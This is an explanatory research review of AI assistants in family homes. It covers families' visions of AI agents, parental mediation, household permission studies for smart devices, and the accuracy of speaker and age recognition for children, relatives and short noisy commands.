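In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) asked families what they would want from future AI. Thirteen parents, each with a child aged 13 to 15, had individual interviews and returned a week later for a two-hour session together. The researchers grouped the families' ideas into three agents. A household manager would handle chores, schedules and suspicious emails, a tutor would help with schoolwork and safety skills, and a "family therapist" would deal with feelings and conflict.

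The families wanted limits on what these agents could share with each other. One father argued that the other agents had no automatic right to the therapist agent's information. Wen and colleagues therefore propose a separate memory for each agent. They would also require the family member's consent before one agent shares information with another. If a teenager mentioned something serious, such as self-harm, the therapist agent would explain that the parents needed to know and help the teenager tell them. It would inform the parents itself if the teenager had not told them within an agreed period, or sooner in an emergency.

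Separating memories by role would still let Ana and Ben share a shopping list through the household manager. The system would still need to know who is speaking, since Mia's conversations with the therapist also have to stay separate from Leo's. Separating memories also does not prevent surveillance. In the researchers' example, the household manager monitors a teenager's messages for harmful content, so the teenager would have privacy from it only in conversations with the other agents.

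The evidence that families prefer several agents is fairly weak. No family has used the proposed system, and the sessions did not compare several agents with one well-designed assistant. The researchers also sometimes assigned a task to an agent that the family had not named. The teenagers disagreed about the therapist. One girl liked the idea of talking to AI about messages from friends that she found hard to discuss with her parents, while a boy told his mother that he didn't need "a talking buddy".

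### Three answers to a frightening question

Suppose Leo hears on the radio that an earthquake has killed hundreds of people, and asks the kitchen display whether one could knock his house down. The table shows what the assistant might do under each type of parental mediation.

| Type | The assistant's response | The parent's part | Evidence from families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | "Your mum asked me to leave news about disasters to her and your dad, because they want to be with you when you hear it. Shall I tell her you asked?" | Ana learns of the question and can talk to Leo or change the limit. | Proposal only |
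| Active mediation | "Strong earthquakes are very rare in Britain. You and your dad could talk about what makes a building safe." | Ben has an easy way into the conversation. | Researchers have tried related prompts, but not this response on a speaker |
| Co-use | The display shows a map of where the earthquake happened. The assistant then stays silent until Ben or Leo asks it for something. | Ben asks what Leo has heard and answers him. | Researchers have tried a related system on a laptop in a laboratory |

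When Ana restricts Leo's use of the assistant, it should apply the limit and tell him that she set it. If it only says that it can't help, Leo can't tell whether Ana, the manufacturer or a fault is responsible. If he knows the limit is Ana's, he can ask her about it if he thinks it is unfair. He can also check the assistant's explanation with her, which may matter because families do not always believe what an AI says about its limits. When one family in Zhang and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT for a nearby restaurant, it replied that it had no access to their location, and both the parent and son concluded that it was lying.

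The assistant can pass on Ana's reason if she has given one, but it should not invent one. If Ana set the limit because she wants to comfort Leo herself, and the assistant tells him that the news is unreliable, she will have to correct an explanation she never gave. Leo is also already frightened, and a refusal may make the story seem worse. The assistant would reduce that risk by briefly reassuring him and naming an adult who is at home, which on a Friday evening means the babysitter.

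Active mediation gives Leo some of the answer immediately and gives his father something to talk about. It fits much of what parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study asked for, including clearer explanations and referrals to adults. Fourteen of those parents also wanted the chatbot to clarify what the child meant. Leo may be scared or may need a fact for school, so perhaps the assistant should ask what he has heard before explaining anything.

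Zhang and colleagues recommend prompts for family conversations but did not test any. Similar prompts have worked in electronic books but not in a creative app. With a smart speaker, the parent may also be elsewhere. If Ben is upstairs, the assistant could send the question to his phone, since an eight-year-old may forget it by dinner.

During co-use, the assistant has to give the parent time to speak. Most voice assistants answer as fast as they can, and if follow-up listening is on, the device could mistake Ben's remarks to Leo for questions to it. A joint session would need a clear start and end, and during it the assistant should respond only when someone addresses it.

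In *Adapting AI to the Moment*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with eight parents to design COMPASS, a system that supports a parent during a conversation with a child. The parent can switch six functions on or off. Four of them provide example situations, possible wording, feedback on the parent's approach and summaries of the conversation, and these update every 30 seconds. The other two create pictures and let the AI speak as a third participant, but only on demand.

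Twenty-one parents used COMPASS in a laboratory with their children, aged 6 to 8, to discuss a difficult subject such as a quarrel with a friend or criticism from a teacher. The functions they used most were suggested wording and summaries. They changed the combination of functions about eight times in a 20-minute conversation, so a fixed "family mode" would probably suit few of them for long.

When children were very upset, parents used example situations and suggested wording less, and relied more on summaries and the AI's own voice. One parent worried that the child might start talking to the AI and lose track of the conversation. Another recalled that after COMPASS drew a picture for a story, the child climbed onto the parent's lap, as in the picture.

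This is the most direct evidence that a parent can use AI during a difficult conversation and still lead it. Mei and colleagues had no comparison group, so the study does not show that the conversations went better than they would have without AI. They also did not measure any later benefit to the children. The design would need to change for a shared kitchen speaker. If the speaker read suggestions to Ben aloud, Leo would hear what his father was about to say, so the advice would have to go to Ben's phone.

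### Support or replacement

An assistant that explains rules can support parents or replace them, depending largely on who decides when it speaks and what reason it gives. KUOW describes an early survey in which Hiniker asked parents what technology they would accept at the dinner table. They preferred screens to smart speakers by a wide margin, and didn't want an Echo telling their child to sit still. Children had similar worries, and some asked whether a speaker would take over things their parents did, such as reading them a story.

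The parents who used COMPASS were more willing to let AI take part than those in the survey. They used its speech function more when they were trying to regulate a child. One parent said that hearing the AI repeat a point "made my opinion more convincing to the child". The two findings are compatible if parents object mainly to losing control. The parent in the laboratory was present and had turned the voice on, whereas the Echo in the survey would have corrected the child's behaviour itself.

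By that standard, an assistant that repeats Ana's reason for a rule while she is at work supports her. If it makes up a reason or grants Leo an exception because he argues well, it is parenting in her place. Parents may want some of this. The parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study expected the chatbot to explain risks and correct misunderstandings itself, often in the same interviews in which they said it should send the child to an adult.

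Even accurate explanations from an assistant could displace parents if children no longer need to ask them. In the Reddit posts, one parent feared that children who have ChatGPT will go to it instead, and one teenager reported confiding only in ChatGPT and telling parents and friends nothing. These accounts show that the worry is realistic, but not how common the problem is or whether the AI caused it. Researchers could investigate both questions with home recordings like those of Beneteau and colleagues, counting how often children take a question to a parent before and after an assistant starts explaining things. They could also compare a version that answers fully with one that leaves part of the answer to the parent.

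## Which household members do people want to allow which actions?

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) asked 425 US adults which people should be allowed to use which capabilities in a smart home. The questions covered smart devices in general, including voice assistants, locks, cameras and lights.

### Why one permission per device is too crude

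First, 31 people sorted 24 relationships into five levels of access. The researchers kept six relationships that covered the whole range: a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting family member, a babysitter and a neighbour. They chose 22 capabilities, from playing music to deleting recorded video. In the main survey, each participant saw one randomly chosen capability and said whether each of the six people should be able to use it always, never or sometimes. The descriptions of these people were fairly specific. For instance, the babysitter works four hours after school three days a week, and the parents have known them for more than six months.

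People's answers varied widely between capabilities of the same device. Averaged over the six relationships, 32.5% would never let the other person play music through a voice assistant, but 59.7% would never let them order goods. With a smart lock, about a quarter would never let others answer the door remotely, while 76.8% would never let them delete the record of who had come in. If the lock had only one permission, a parent who wanted a babysitter to be able to open the door to a delivery driver would also have to let the babysitter delete that record.

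The person's relationship to the respondent mattered just as much. On average across the capabilities, 93.5% of respondents would always allow a spouse, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for the 8-year-old and 0.7% for a neighbour. For the 8-year-old, 69.4% chose "never". Answers for the 8-year-old and the 16-year-old differed most clearly on online orders. While 94.7% would never let the 8-year-old place one, 73.7% would sometimes let the 16-year-old, often with supervision or a limit on purchases.

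A person's role in the house also affected what participants would allow them to do. Participants treated babysitters and visiting relatives much alike overall, but 57.1% would never let a visiting relative watch live video from the home's cameras, compared with 33.3% for a babysitter. A visiting relative has less use for the video than a babysitter, who might need it to look after a child.

Each figure for a single capability comes from only about 19 people, because the 425 participants were divided among 22 capabilities. The 94.7% is 18 out of 19 people, and the 73.7% is 14 out of 19, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 88%. The contrast between the children is still convincing, because only four of the 19 would never let the teenager order. The averages across all capabilities are more stable.

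The answers were also hypothetical. Participants had to imagine whichever of the six people they did not have in their lives, and some had never used a smart home device. It is mildly reassuring that views on the 8-year-old did not differ significantly between people who lived with a child of that age, people who once had and people who never had. But He and colleagues recruited only adults, through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the actions they asked about, ordering goods on a shared account was the closest to what today's assistants can do. They did not ask about a device that could book a holiday or navigate a website by itself.

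### Default rules and where they clash

Setting permissions for six people and 22 capabilities takes 132 separate decisions, which few families would sit down to make. He et al. therefore looked for combinations of person and capability on which nearly everyone agreed and proposed these as default settings.

| Who | Proposed default |
|---|---|
| Everyone | May adjust the lighting while at home. May not delete log files. |
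| Spouse | May use everything except log deletion. Nobody else has unconditional access to administrative features or online purchases. |
| Child at elementary school | May not use any capability without supervision. |
| Visitors, including babysitters and neighbours | May use capabilities only while in the house, and may not use those of locks, doors or cameras. |
| Babysitter | May adjust only the lighting and temperature. |

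Some of these rules contradict each other. When Leo is alone in his bedroom, one rule lets him turn on the light because he is at home, and another forbids it because nobody is supervising him. The ban on doors is also hard to reconcile with the survey, in which 66.7% of respondents would sometimes let a babysitter answer the doorbell and 77.8% would sometimes let a visiting relative. A yes-or-no default can't express "sometimes", which may be why the list has no specific rule for teenagers.

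The purchase rule has better support. Most participants (78.9%) would let only a spouse buy online without conditions, but 84.2% would accept a purchase by someone else if the homeowner had explicitly agreed. Amazon turns on voice purchasing by default, which is far less restrictive.

### Age, place, time and company

Many people who answer "sometimes" have a condition in mind. Age was the most influential of the eight conditions He et al. asked about, mattering to 78.1% of participants on average. Participants' explanations suggest that age mostly stood for maturity, and one participant rejected age in favour of how capable the person was with technology. In *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes* (2020), respondents thought younger relatives had the technical skill to handle a smart home but worried whether they would use it responsibly. Reaching a set age is therefore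 a poor trigger for new permissions, although software can easily check it.

The room a camera was in affected 81% of answers about live video, since a view of the garage reveals less than a view of a bedroom. Time of day affected 68.4% of answers about music, which people wanted to stop by the evening so that others could rest. About half of all participants would also consider how someone had recently used the device, withdrawing access after misuse or extending it after good behaviour.

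Who else was at home mattered to 43.6% of participants, but they disagreed about how. Some would allow more when the owner was present, because the owner could supervise, while others would allow less, because the person could ask the owner to do it instead. If Ana is in the kitchen when Leo asks for a film, the assistant cannot tell from her presence alone whether she would want it to say yes, so it needs a rule from her or has to ask her.

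A permission that holds only under certain conditions, such as while a parent is at home, requires the system to detect those conditions. *Making Interactions with Home IoT Devices More Secure, Private, and Usable* (He, 2022) compares the sensors that could do this by their security, privacy and ease of use. It also reports that smart homes at that time still followed the administrator and guest model used by general-purpose computers.

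### When the system allows or refuses the wrong person

He and colleagues also asked how much trouble a mistake would cause. Only people who had answered "never" judged the effect of wrongly allowing someone, so these answers come from the more cautious part of the sample. Of these people, 79% said that letting the 8-year-old order online would be a major inconvenience, and one imagined the child spending "a ton of money". For wrongly allowing a neighbour, 64.1% expected a major inconvenience. For visiting relatives, 70% called a mistake a minor inconvenience or none, compared with 58% for babysitters.

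People who had answered "always" judged how inconvenient it would be if the system wrongly refused someone. They were most concerned about locks. 63.9% thought it would be a major inconvenience if someone were wrongly stopped from seeing whether the front door was locked, partly because they feared that such a fault could leave a person outside. Several participants expected arguments if the system refused a spouse, and one did not want a spouse "to think I did not trust them".

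An assistant should ask for stronger evidence of identity before ordering goods than before playing a song. It also needs a quick way to correct itself when it wrongly refuses Ben, because he may think Ana decided to refuse him, whereas a visitor would only be annoyed.

### What seven households did with real controls

People may not use the controls they ask for. For *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) built a phone app with many of the features that earlier studies recommended and gave it to seven households near Seattle for about a month. Nineteen people took part, including couples, roommates and parents with children.

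The app gave each person the role of administrator, child or guest, and only administrators could change settings. A household could reserve a device for named people, or block anyone who was not nearby. A supervision setting let a restricted person use a device while an authorised person was nearby. The app could also send a request to someone with more authority, who approved or refused it immediately.

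Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then settled on the loosest setting. Only one household, a flat of three roommates, kept any limits on using devices. Each roommate reserved control of the lights in her own bedroom. They found this comforting, though none of them ever tried to switch on another's lights. Two families used the roles to protect the configuration. In one, a woman gave her husband the child role because he had once caused confusion by pairing some devices several times. In the other, a mother stopped two of her children from changing the automatic porch light.

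Trust was the most common reason for not restricting access. Couples and roommates did not expect each other to misuse a lamp, and one mother said she would let her responsible teenager control the lights from school. Restrictions were also inconvenient. People forgot to turn off lights far more often than anyone abused remote control, so they wanted everyone to be able to turn the lights off from anywhere.

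Complexity discouraged other people from setting up access controls. Two parents asked to set location limits for each person as well as each device, so Zeng and Roesner added the feature. The change multiplied the number of options by the number of users, so a home with 14 devices and six people would have 252 options instead of 42. One of those parents had wanted her nanny to control the lights only while in the house, but she never added the nanny to the app because setting it up seemed like too much effort.

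In the same trial, one mother gave her mother-in-law access through an Amazon Echo instead of having her install the app, but none of the app's restrictions applied to commands given through the Echo. The mother also wanted the Echo to recognise voices, because her youngest son had no phone but could control devices by speaking. Similarly, a limit on Leo that exists only in Ana's phone app would not apply when he spoke to a voice assistant.

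The trial may have understated how much use families have for permissions. All seven households were cooperative enough to volunteer together, and the researchers interviewed each as a group, which would discourage complaints about a partner or parent. The app mostly controlled lights and simple sensors, not cameras or purchases. Participants in the 2018 survey were also fairly relaxed about lights, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Together they support setting a few firm limits on actions that cost money or compromise privacy, and leaving the rest to ordinary household manners.

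### What children say, and what changes with AI agents

Research that includes children is newer and consists mostly of interviews. In *Families are messy* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues interviewed parents and had their children, aged 6 to 11, lead tours of their smart homes. The nine families, most of them affluent, more often renegotiated their rules than applied fixed ones, and the paper recommends controls that help parents and children compromise. In *FamiData Hub* (2025), 30 children and 25 parents discussed the data that smart homes collect and described losing control over their own family norms.

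Teenagers may disagree with adults, particularly about the records that household devices keep. *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026) cites earlier research in which parents and teenagers differed over the photographs and text logs that connected locks and cameras produce. The adults in the 2018 survey thought that nobody should delete a lock's log, but such a log can show when a teenager comes home late. The teenagers interviewed by Wen and colleagues wanted to discuss safety problems with an AI agent before raising them with their parents on their own terms. But one family in that study suggested that the agent should alert the mother if her child used her shopping account to buy beer. A teenager can therefore want private conversations with the agent and still accept oversight of spending.

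The high trust in spouses is also an ideal that not all households meet. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, men often controlled the devices and permissions in participants' own homes. One participant's father held the only administrator rights. An account that gives a partner fewer powers than most people consider fair can cause ordinary friction, and in an abusive home it can cause much more serious harm.

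AI agents make defaults harder to choose. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 203 US adults imagined a future assistant and decided which personal data it could share with which app. Answers varied widely between people, as summarized in *PrivacySIM* (2026), and the same person might share their location for one purpose but not another. Few requests received a uniform yes or no. Participants decided only about their own data, so answers could vary even more within a family.

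An agent's permissions also have to cover how much it may do before checking with someone. In the workshops for *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), one adult wanted a slider to set how much the assistant planned before asking, and an older adult wanted to limit the assistant to reminders. A child suggested that it give homework hints instead of answers. Developers have not yet made such choices easy. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

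One of these gaps may be easier to close now than in 2019. Participants in the Seattle trial could explain what they wanted in conversation, even when they struggled to set it in a menu. Ana could tell an assistant that the babysitter may use the lights and the door until eleven, then check the assistant's rule before activating it.

### A starting table for Ana and Ben's household

The table gives settings that Ana might start from. *E* marks a setting supported by the answers of most surveyed adults, or by the defaults derived from those answers. *J* marks a judgement that goes beyond the evidence or departs from it.

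| Action | Ben | Mia, 15 | Leo, 8 | Grandmother | Babysitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play music | Yes (E) | Until late evening (E) | Until bedtime (E) | During her visit (E) | During her shift (J) |
| Adjust lights while at home | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (J) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) |
| Order goods | Yes (E) | With a parent's approval (E) | No (E) | With a parent's approval (E) | With a parent's approval (E) |
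| Answer and unlock the front door | Yes (E) | When at home (J) | No (J) | During her visit (E) | During her shift (E) |
| Add people or devices | Yes (E) | With a parent's approval (E) | No (E) | No (E) | No (E) |
| Delete conversation history | Own requests (J) | Own requests (J) | No (J) | Own requests (J) | No (J) |

The *E* cells are not equally well supported. The grandmother's cells are based on findings about a visiting relative, whom the researchers described as someone the participant had grown up with. Mia's cells show what adults would allow a 16-year-old, not what she would consider fair.

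The babysitter may play music here, contrary to the proposed default, because music does little harm and may help settle a child. Leo may control the lights for the same reason. Leo may not control the door, because the study by He and colleagues did not cover an 8-year-old answering it. They assumed that the child had no smartphone, but a child can use a speaker without one.

The bottom row is based entirely on judgement. A lock's log helps a family find out who entered the house, which is a good reason to stop anyone from erasing it. The case for preserving a conversation history against Mia's wishes is much weaker, because it may contain her question about contraception. Ben's unconditional permission to order goods may also need a spending limit. Survey participants were picturing purchases on a shared shopping account, and a couple who trust each other to buy groceries might still want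 the assistant to check with both of them before it books a holiday.

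## How can an assistant tell who is speaking, and what should it do when it is unsure?

Ana's permissions for Ben, Mia, Leo, the grandmother and the babysitter only work if the assistant can tell who is making each request. On a shared smart speaker, it relies mainly on speaker recognition, which estimates who is talking from the sound of their voice. The estimate is least reliable for children, for relatives who sound alike and for short commands in noisy rooms, all of which are found in a family kitchen. The assistant therefore needs rules for what to do when it is unsure, as well as a good recogniser.

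### From a voice to a match

*ChildAugment* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2024) divides the process of recognising a speaker into training, enrolment and verification. In training, which happens before the family buys the device, a developer uses recordings of many people to teach a neural network to turn a stretch of speech into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. Two clips of the same person should produce similar lists, even if the words differ.

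Enrolment creates a voice profile for each member of the household. *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (Sholokhov, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds. In active enrolment, Ana repeats the wake word or reads set sentences aloud. In passive enrolment, the device collects speech during ordinary use, groups the clips that sound alike, and may then ask for the person's consent to create a profile. Either way, the system can store the average of a person's embeddings as the profile.

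When somebody says "order more cat food", the network turns the sound into a new embedding and compares it with every profile. A common measure is cosine similarity:

*s*(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors. Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps the score between −1 and 1. Real embeddings often contain 192 numbers, but this example uses two. If the new clip is (4, 3), Ana's profile is (3, 4) and Leo's is (4, −3), then Ana scores 24/25 = 0.96 and Leo scores 7/25 = 0.28. *Homebot* (2026), which describes an AI agent for the home, uses this measure to separate what belongs to one family member from what the household shares.

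The system has to compare each profile's score with a threshold that somebody has chosen, because a score of 0.96 for Ana does not mean a 96% chance that she is speaking. If no profile reaches the threshold, Sholokhov and colleagues put the speaker in an extra category, "none of the known speakers". Without it, the system would match the visiting grandmother to whichever relative she sounded most like.

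Some systems also update a profile after each confident match:

new profile = *α* × new embedding + (1 − *α*) × old profile

With *α* = 0.1, the new clip contributes a tenth of the updated profile. Updating lets a profile follow a child's changing voice, but it can also reinforce errors. If the system mistakes Mia for Ana, the update moves Ana's profile towards Mia's voice, which makes the same mistake more likely next time.

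### Identification, verification and age estimation

*Identification* means working out which household member is speaking, and it suits requests such as "play my music". *Verification* means checking whether the speaker is one particular person, such as Ana, and it suits purchases. *Age estimation* means estimating whether the speaker is a child. It needs no enrolment, so it works for a visiting friend of Leo's, but it cannot distinguish Ana from the babysitter.

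Even when Ana's profile is the closest match of five, the match may be poor evidence that she is speaking. Each extra profile also gives a stranger another chance to match somebody. If a guest has a 5% chance of passing for each of five people, and those chances are independent, the guest has a 23% chance of passing for at least one of them.

The same effect limits how reliably a system can verify a speaker by voice. Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019), in *Voice Biometrics Security*, estimated that a system would accept the most similar of 100,000 strangers' voices 98% of the time. A family has far fewer voices, but its members may sound more alike than strangers do.

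### False accepts, false rejects and repeated attempts

A *false accept* occurs when the system treats a speaker as someone they are not, and a *false reject* when it fails to recognise someone who is enrolled. *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) gives the usual definitions:

false-accept rate = impostor attempts accepted / all impostor attempts

false-reject rate = genuine attempts rejected / all genuine attempts

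"Impostor" here means anyone other than the enrolled person, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer tests Ana's profile with 100 clips of Ana and 100 of other people. At a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts 12 of the other people's clips and rejects 2 of Ana's. At 0.7, it accepts 1 of the other people's clips and rejects 15 of Ana's. At 0.6, it makes 5 errors of each kind, so its *equal error rate* is 5%.

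The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, makes systems easy to compare. Guessing would score 50%. A product can use a different threshold, and can set a higher one for purchases than for lights.

A rate that looks low for one attempt can still be too high for a determined child. If the false-accept rate is 5% and Leo makes ten independent attempts to order something as Ana, the chance that at least one succeeds is

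1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Real attempts are correlated, because Leo makes them all in the same room. All ten may fail if his voice is very unlike Ana's, or most may succeed if it is close. The assistant should still treat repeated failures as evidence against the next attempt, and require another form of proof after two or three. Three independent attempts would give Leo about a 14% chance of passing as Ana at least once.

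### Why children are harder to recognise

Networks trained mainly on adults' speech handle children's voices badly, because children's smaller vocal tracts resonate at higher frequencies and their pronunciation is still developing. Developers also have less children's speech to train networks on. According to Singh and colleagues, the public collections of children's speech have fewer speakers, ages and recording sessions than the large adult ones, and a widely used collection of about 1,100 American children has only one session per child.

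*An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification* (Zheng, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap using that collection. It compared an adult-trained network, a version of that network adapted to children, and a combination of the two. The table gives the equal error rates.

| Speakers | Adult-trained | Adapted to children | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 30.65% | 8.90% | 8.90% |
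| Grade 3 (about Leo's age) | 26.85% | 6.40% | 6.40% |
| Grade 10 (about Mia's age) | 6.15% | 3.20% | 4.00% |
| Adults | 0.80% | 7.01% | 1.89% |

Adapting the network to children made it nearly nine times worse on adults. The combined system avoids most of that loss by running both networks, estimating whether the speaker is a child or an adult, and giving more weight to the network for that age group. It still makes more than twice as many errors on adults as the network trained only on adults. A household would probably accept those extra errors so that the assistant can recognise Leo.

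These results probably overstate the systems' accuracy, because each child's clips came from a single session and children's voices change within months. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of these changes using Indiana University recordings of eight children, made every year from Grade 1 to Grade 4. The researchers enrolled each child with speech from one grade and tested the system on speech from the same or a later grade. They also tried adding a module that makes the network less sensitive to fine details that change with age, together with extra training on synthetic copies of children's speech.

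| Time between enrolment and test | Baseline equal error rate | With both improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | 17.9% | 13.3% |
| One year | 30.8% | 24.8% |
| Two years | 36.6% | 31.7% |
| Three years | 34.7% | 32.6% |

The rates in the table are averages over the grades that fit each gap. With only eight children, the small fall in the baseline's rate from two years to three is probably chance. The increase after a single year is much larger, and even the improved system was wrong about a quarter of the time. If Leo enrols at seven and nobody updates his profile, it may be of little use by his eighth birthday. Re-enrolling children at least once a year seems a reasonable minimum, but yearly recordings can't show whether six months would be too long.

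Recognising people from everyday speech is difficult even when they enrolled recently. *Speaker Verification Under Real Classroom Conditions for English Speech* (Tabatabaee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on recordings from American maths lessons in grades 6 to 8. Pupils and teachers enrolled by reading a passage for 30 to 60 seconds, and the researchers then tried to recognise them during lessons. An off-the-shelf system had an average equal error rate of 20.3%, and the best system, trained on recordings from other classrooms, had 15.4%. Group discussions were harder because other children were talking in the background. A classroom is noisier than most kitchens, but as in home use, people enrolled by reading carefully and then spoke normally.

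Older results look much better, but they come from easier conditions. Safavi, Najafian and colleagues (2012), in *Speaker Recognition for Children's Speech*, reported equal error rates of 2.1% for children from kindergarten to Grade 2, 1.33% for grades 3 to 6 and 0.64% for grades 7 to 10. Their system also identified a child from a class of 30 with 90% accuracy for the youngest group and 99% for the oldest. The children wore headsets, and the system had 48 seconds of speech for enrolment and 10 seconds for each test, whereas a command to a device across the kitchen may last two seconds. The finding that younger children are harder to recognise has held up.

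### Relatives who sound alike

Most speaker recognition tests measure how well a system can tell a person from strangers, but at home it usually has to tell them from relatives. Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, tested both cases with recordings of actors, musicians, politicians and their families. Their best system had an equal error rate of 5.26% when distinguishing people from unrelated speakers and 9.83% when distinguishing them from family members. Relatives of the same gender, such as two sisters, were harder to tell apart than a brother and sister.

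Relatives made up only 3.4% of the comparisons with other speakers, so the overall error rate of 5.41% barely reflected the difficulty of telling relatives apart. In Ana's kitchen, nearly all the comparisons are between relatives. The recordings are not a sample of children, and Leo's voice may be easier to distinguish from his mother's than Mia's is. But the recordings suggest that a manufacturer's average for the general public could understate errors at home by about half.

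The small size of a household can also help, because a system for one home only has to learn what distinguishes the people who live there. *Graph-based Multi-View Fusion and Local Adaptation* (2022) notes that household members often have similar voices and share acoustic conditions, and that systems have only a few enrolment clips from each person. Amazon researchers added a comparison tuned to each household (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets*). It reduced the equal error rate by 45% to 71% in simulated households of two to seven similar voices, and by 49.2% on Amazon's internal data. These are relative reductions, so a 49.2% reduction would lower an error rate of 10% to about 5%.

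### Short commands, noise and overlapping speech

A speaker recogniser that is almost perfect on a standard test can be much less accurate in difficult conditions. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, cite a system with an equal error rate of 0.14% on a familiar set of celebrity recordings. When they tested 18 public systems under 11 kinds of difficult condition, including distance, noise and emotional speech, the best averaged 9.96%.

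Speaker recognition systems make far fewer errors on longer clips. On one set of recordings, the average error across the 18 systems fell from 31.2% for half-second clips to 4.7% for three-second clips. On another, it fell from 36.1% to 15.6%. Household commands usually last one or two seconds, according to Sholokhov and colleagues, so a command like "lights off" gives the assistant much less speech to analyze than a full sentence.

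Homes are also noisy. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (Li, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) describes household recordings full of appliances, television and older siblings talking far from the microphone. In one collection, from families with babies aged 6 to 18 months, 7.5% of the speech overlapped. Shangguan and colleagues found that the average error rate rose from 4.8% with light overlap to 17.6% with heavy overlap in one set of recordings, and from 14.8% to 30.0% in another.

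When people talk over each other, an assistant may also treat one person's words as if they had another person's authority. Suppose Ana is ordering cat food and Leo shouts "and a chocolate cake!" before she has finished. If the system treats the whole clip as Ana's, it will add the cake to her order. To avoid this, it can separate the voices before identifying the speakers, or read the order back, which would also catch mistakes in separating the voices.

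Emotion can also make a speaker harder to recognise. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error rate of 8.3% when people enrolled and later spoke in a neutral voice, and 25.6% when they enrolled in a neutral voice but later sounded fearful. These averages cover 12 models, including five that were not specifically trained to distinguish speakers, and the two sets of comparisons were not exactly matched. The increase may therefore be somewhat different in a good commercial system, but it is still a strong reason for an assistant to always respond to a call for help, whether or not it recognises the speaker.

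### Broadcasts, recordings and synthetic voices

Speaker recognition gives some protection when a television advertisement wakes the device, because the presenter's voice should not match any family member's profile. The harm then depends on what the household allows an unknown voice to do. For example, an advertisement could place an order if the device accepts orders from any voice.

With follow-up listening, an assistant that checks Ana's voice only at the start of a conversation could mistake a line from a film or a remark from Leo for her next request. It should therefore check the voice at every turn.

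A recording or synthetic copy of Ana's voice is a different problem because it is made to sound like her. Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues describe detectors that look for the way a loudspeaker alters sound, or for flaws in artificial speech. Synthetic voices have improved greatly since that paper appeared, so those flaws may no longer be present. Even a perfect detector would not help when a real daughter sounds like her mother. The assistant should therefore require more than a matching voice for payments and door locks.

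### Judging whether a voice belongs to a child

A product could avoid some enrolment by estimating a speaker's age from their voice. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked three language models that accept audio whether speakers aged 5 to 11 were over 13. The models wrongly answered yes in 2.5% to 42.5% of the responses that gave an answer, depending on the model and recording. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Audio Preview, and newer ones may do better.

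The models judged children's ages better when they could hear the voice. From 30-second recordings, Gemini judged 11.6% of the children to be over 13, and GPT-4o 2.5%. From transcripts of the same speech alone, both models judged more than half of the children to be over 13. An assistant that transcribes speech before passing it to a language model would have the same handicap unless another component examined the sound. Even with audio, the models' age estimates were rough. On a set of short scripted clips, Gemini's estimates were off by 1.5 years on average, while guessing seven for every child would have been off by only 1.1.

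Repeated attempts are also a problem here. In the tests with background noise, Gemini wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 6.1% of its answers, but it assessed each child 27 times and made the mistake at least once for 67.9% of them. If the errors had been independent and equally likely for every child, that share would have been about 82%. The mistakes therefore clustered on certain children, but a child who kept trying would still often be judged over 13 at least once.

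Stewart and colleagues also found faults that an ordinary check would miss. A software library garbled the recordings sent to Gemini, which still gave confident age estimates, averaging 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4. OpenAI then replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview with a model that refused every question about whether a child was over 13 or 18. A manufacturer that had tested only the original model would not have known that its age check had stopped working. Manufacturers need to retest the whole system, from microphone to answer, after each update.

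When the model refuses to answer, the product has to use a default. It can "fail safe" and treat the speaker as a child, or "fail open" and treat the speaker as an adult. On six-second clips, GPT-4o was wrong in 42.5% of the answers it gave. With its refusals included, the product would have treated 14.7% of cases as over 13 if it failed safe, and 80.1% if it failed open.

Asking for both an age and a yes-or-no answer, and treating the speaker as over 13 only if the two agree, reduced the error rate on audio to below 3% in ten of twelve tests. In one of the other two, however, 23.6% of children passed as over 13 at least once over repeated tries. Age estimation is useful for choosing a gentler answer for an unfamiliar voice, but an assistant should not use it to unlock anything a child must not have.

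### How sure is sure enough?

The assistant can be more or less demanding depending on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the speaker is the right person, *B* the benefit of serving the right person and *C* the cost of serving the wrong one. If doing nothing counts as zero, acting is worthwhile when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

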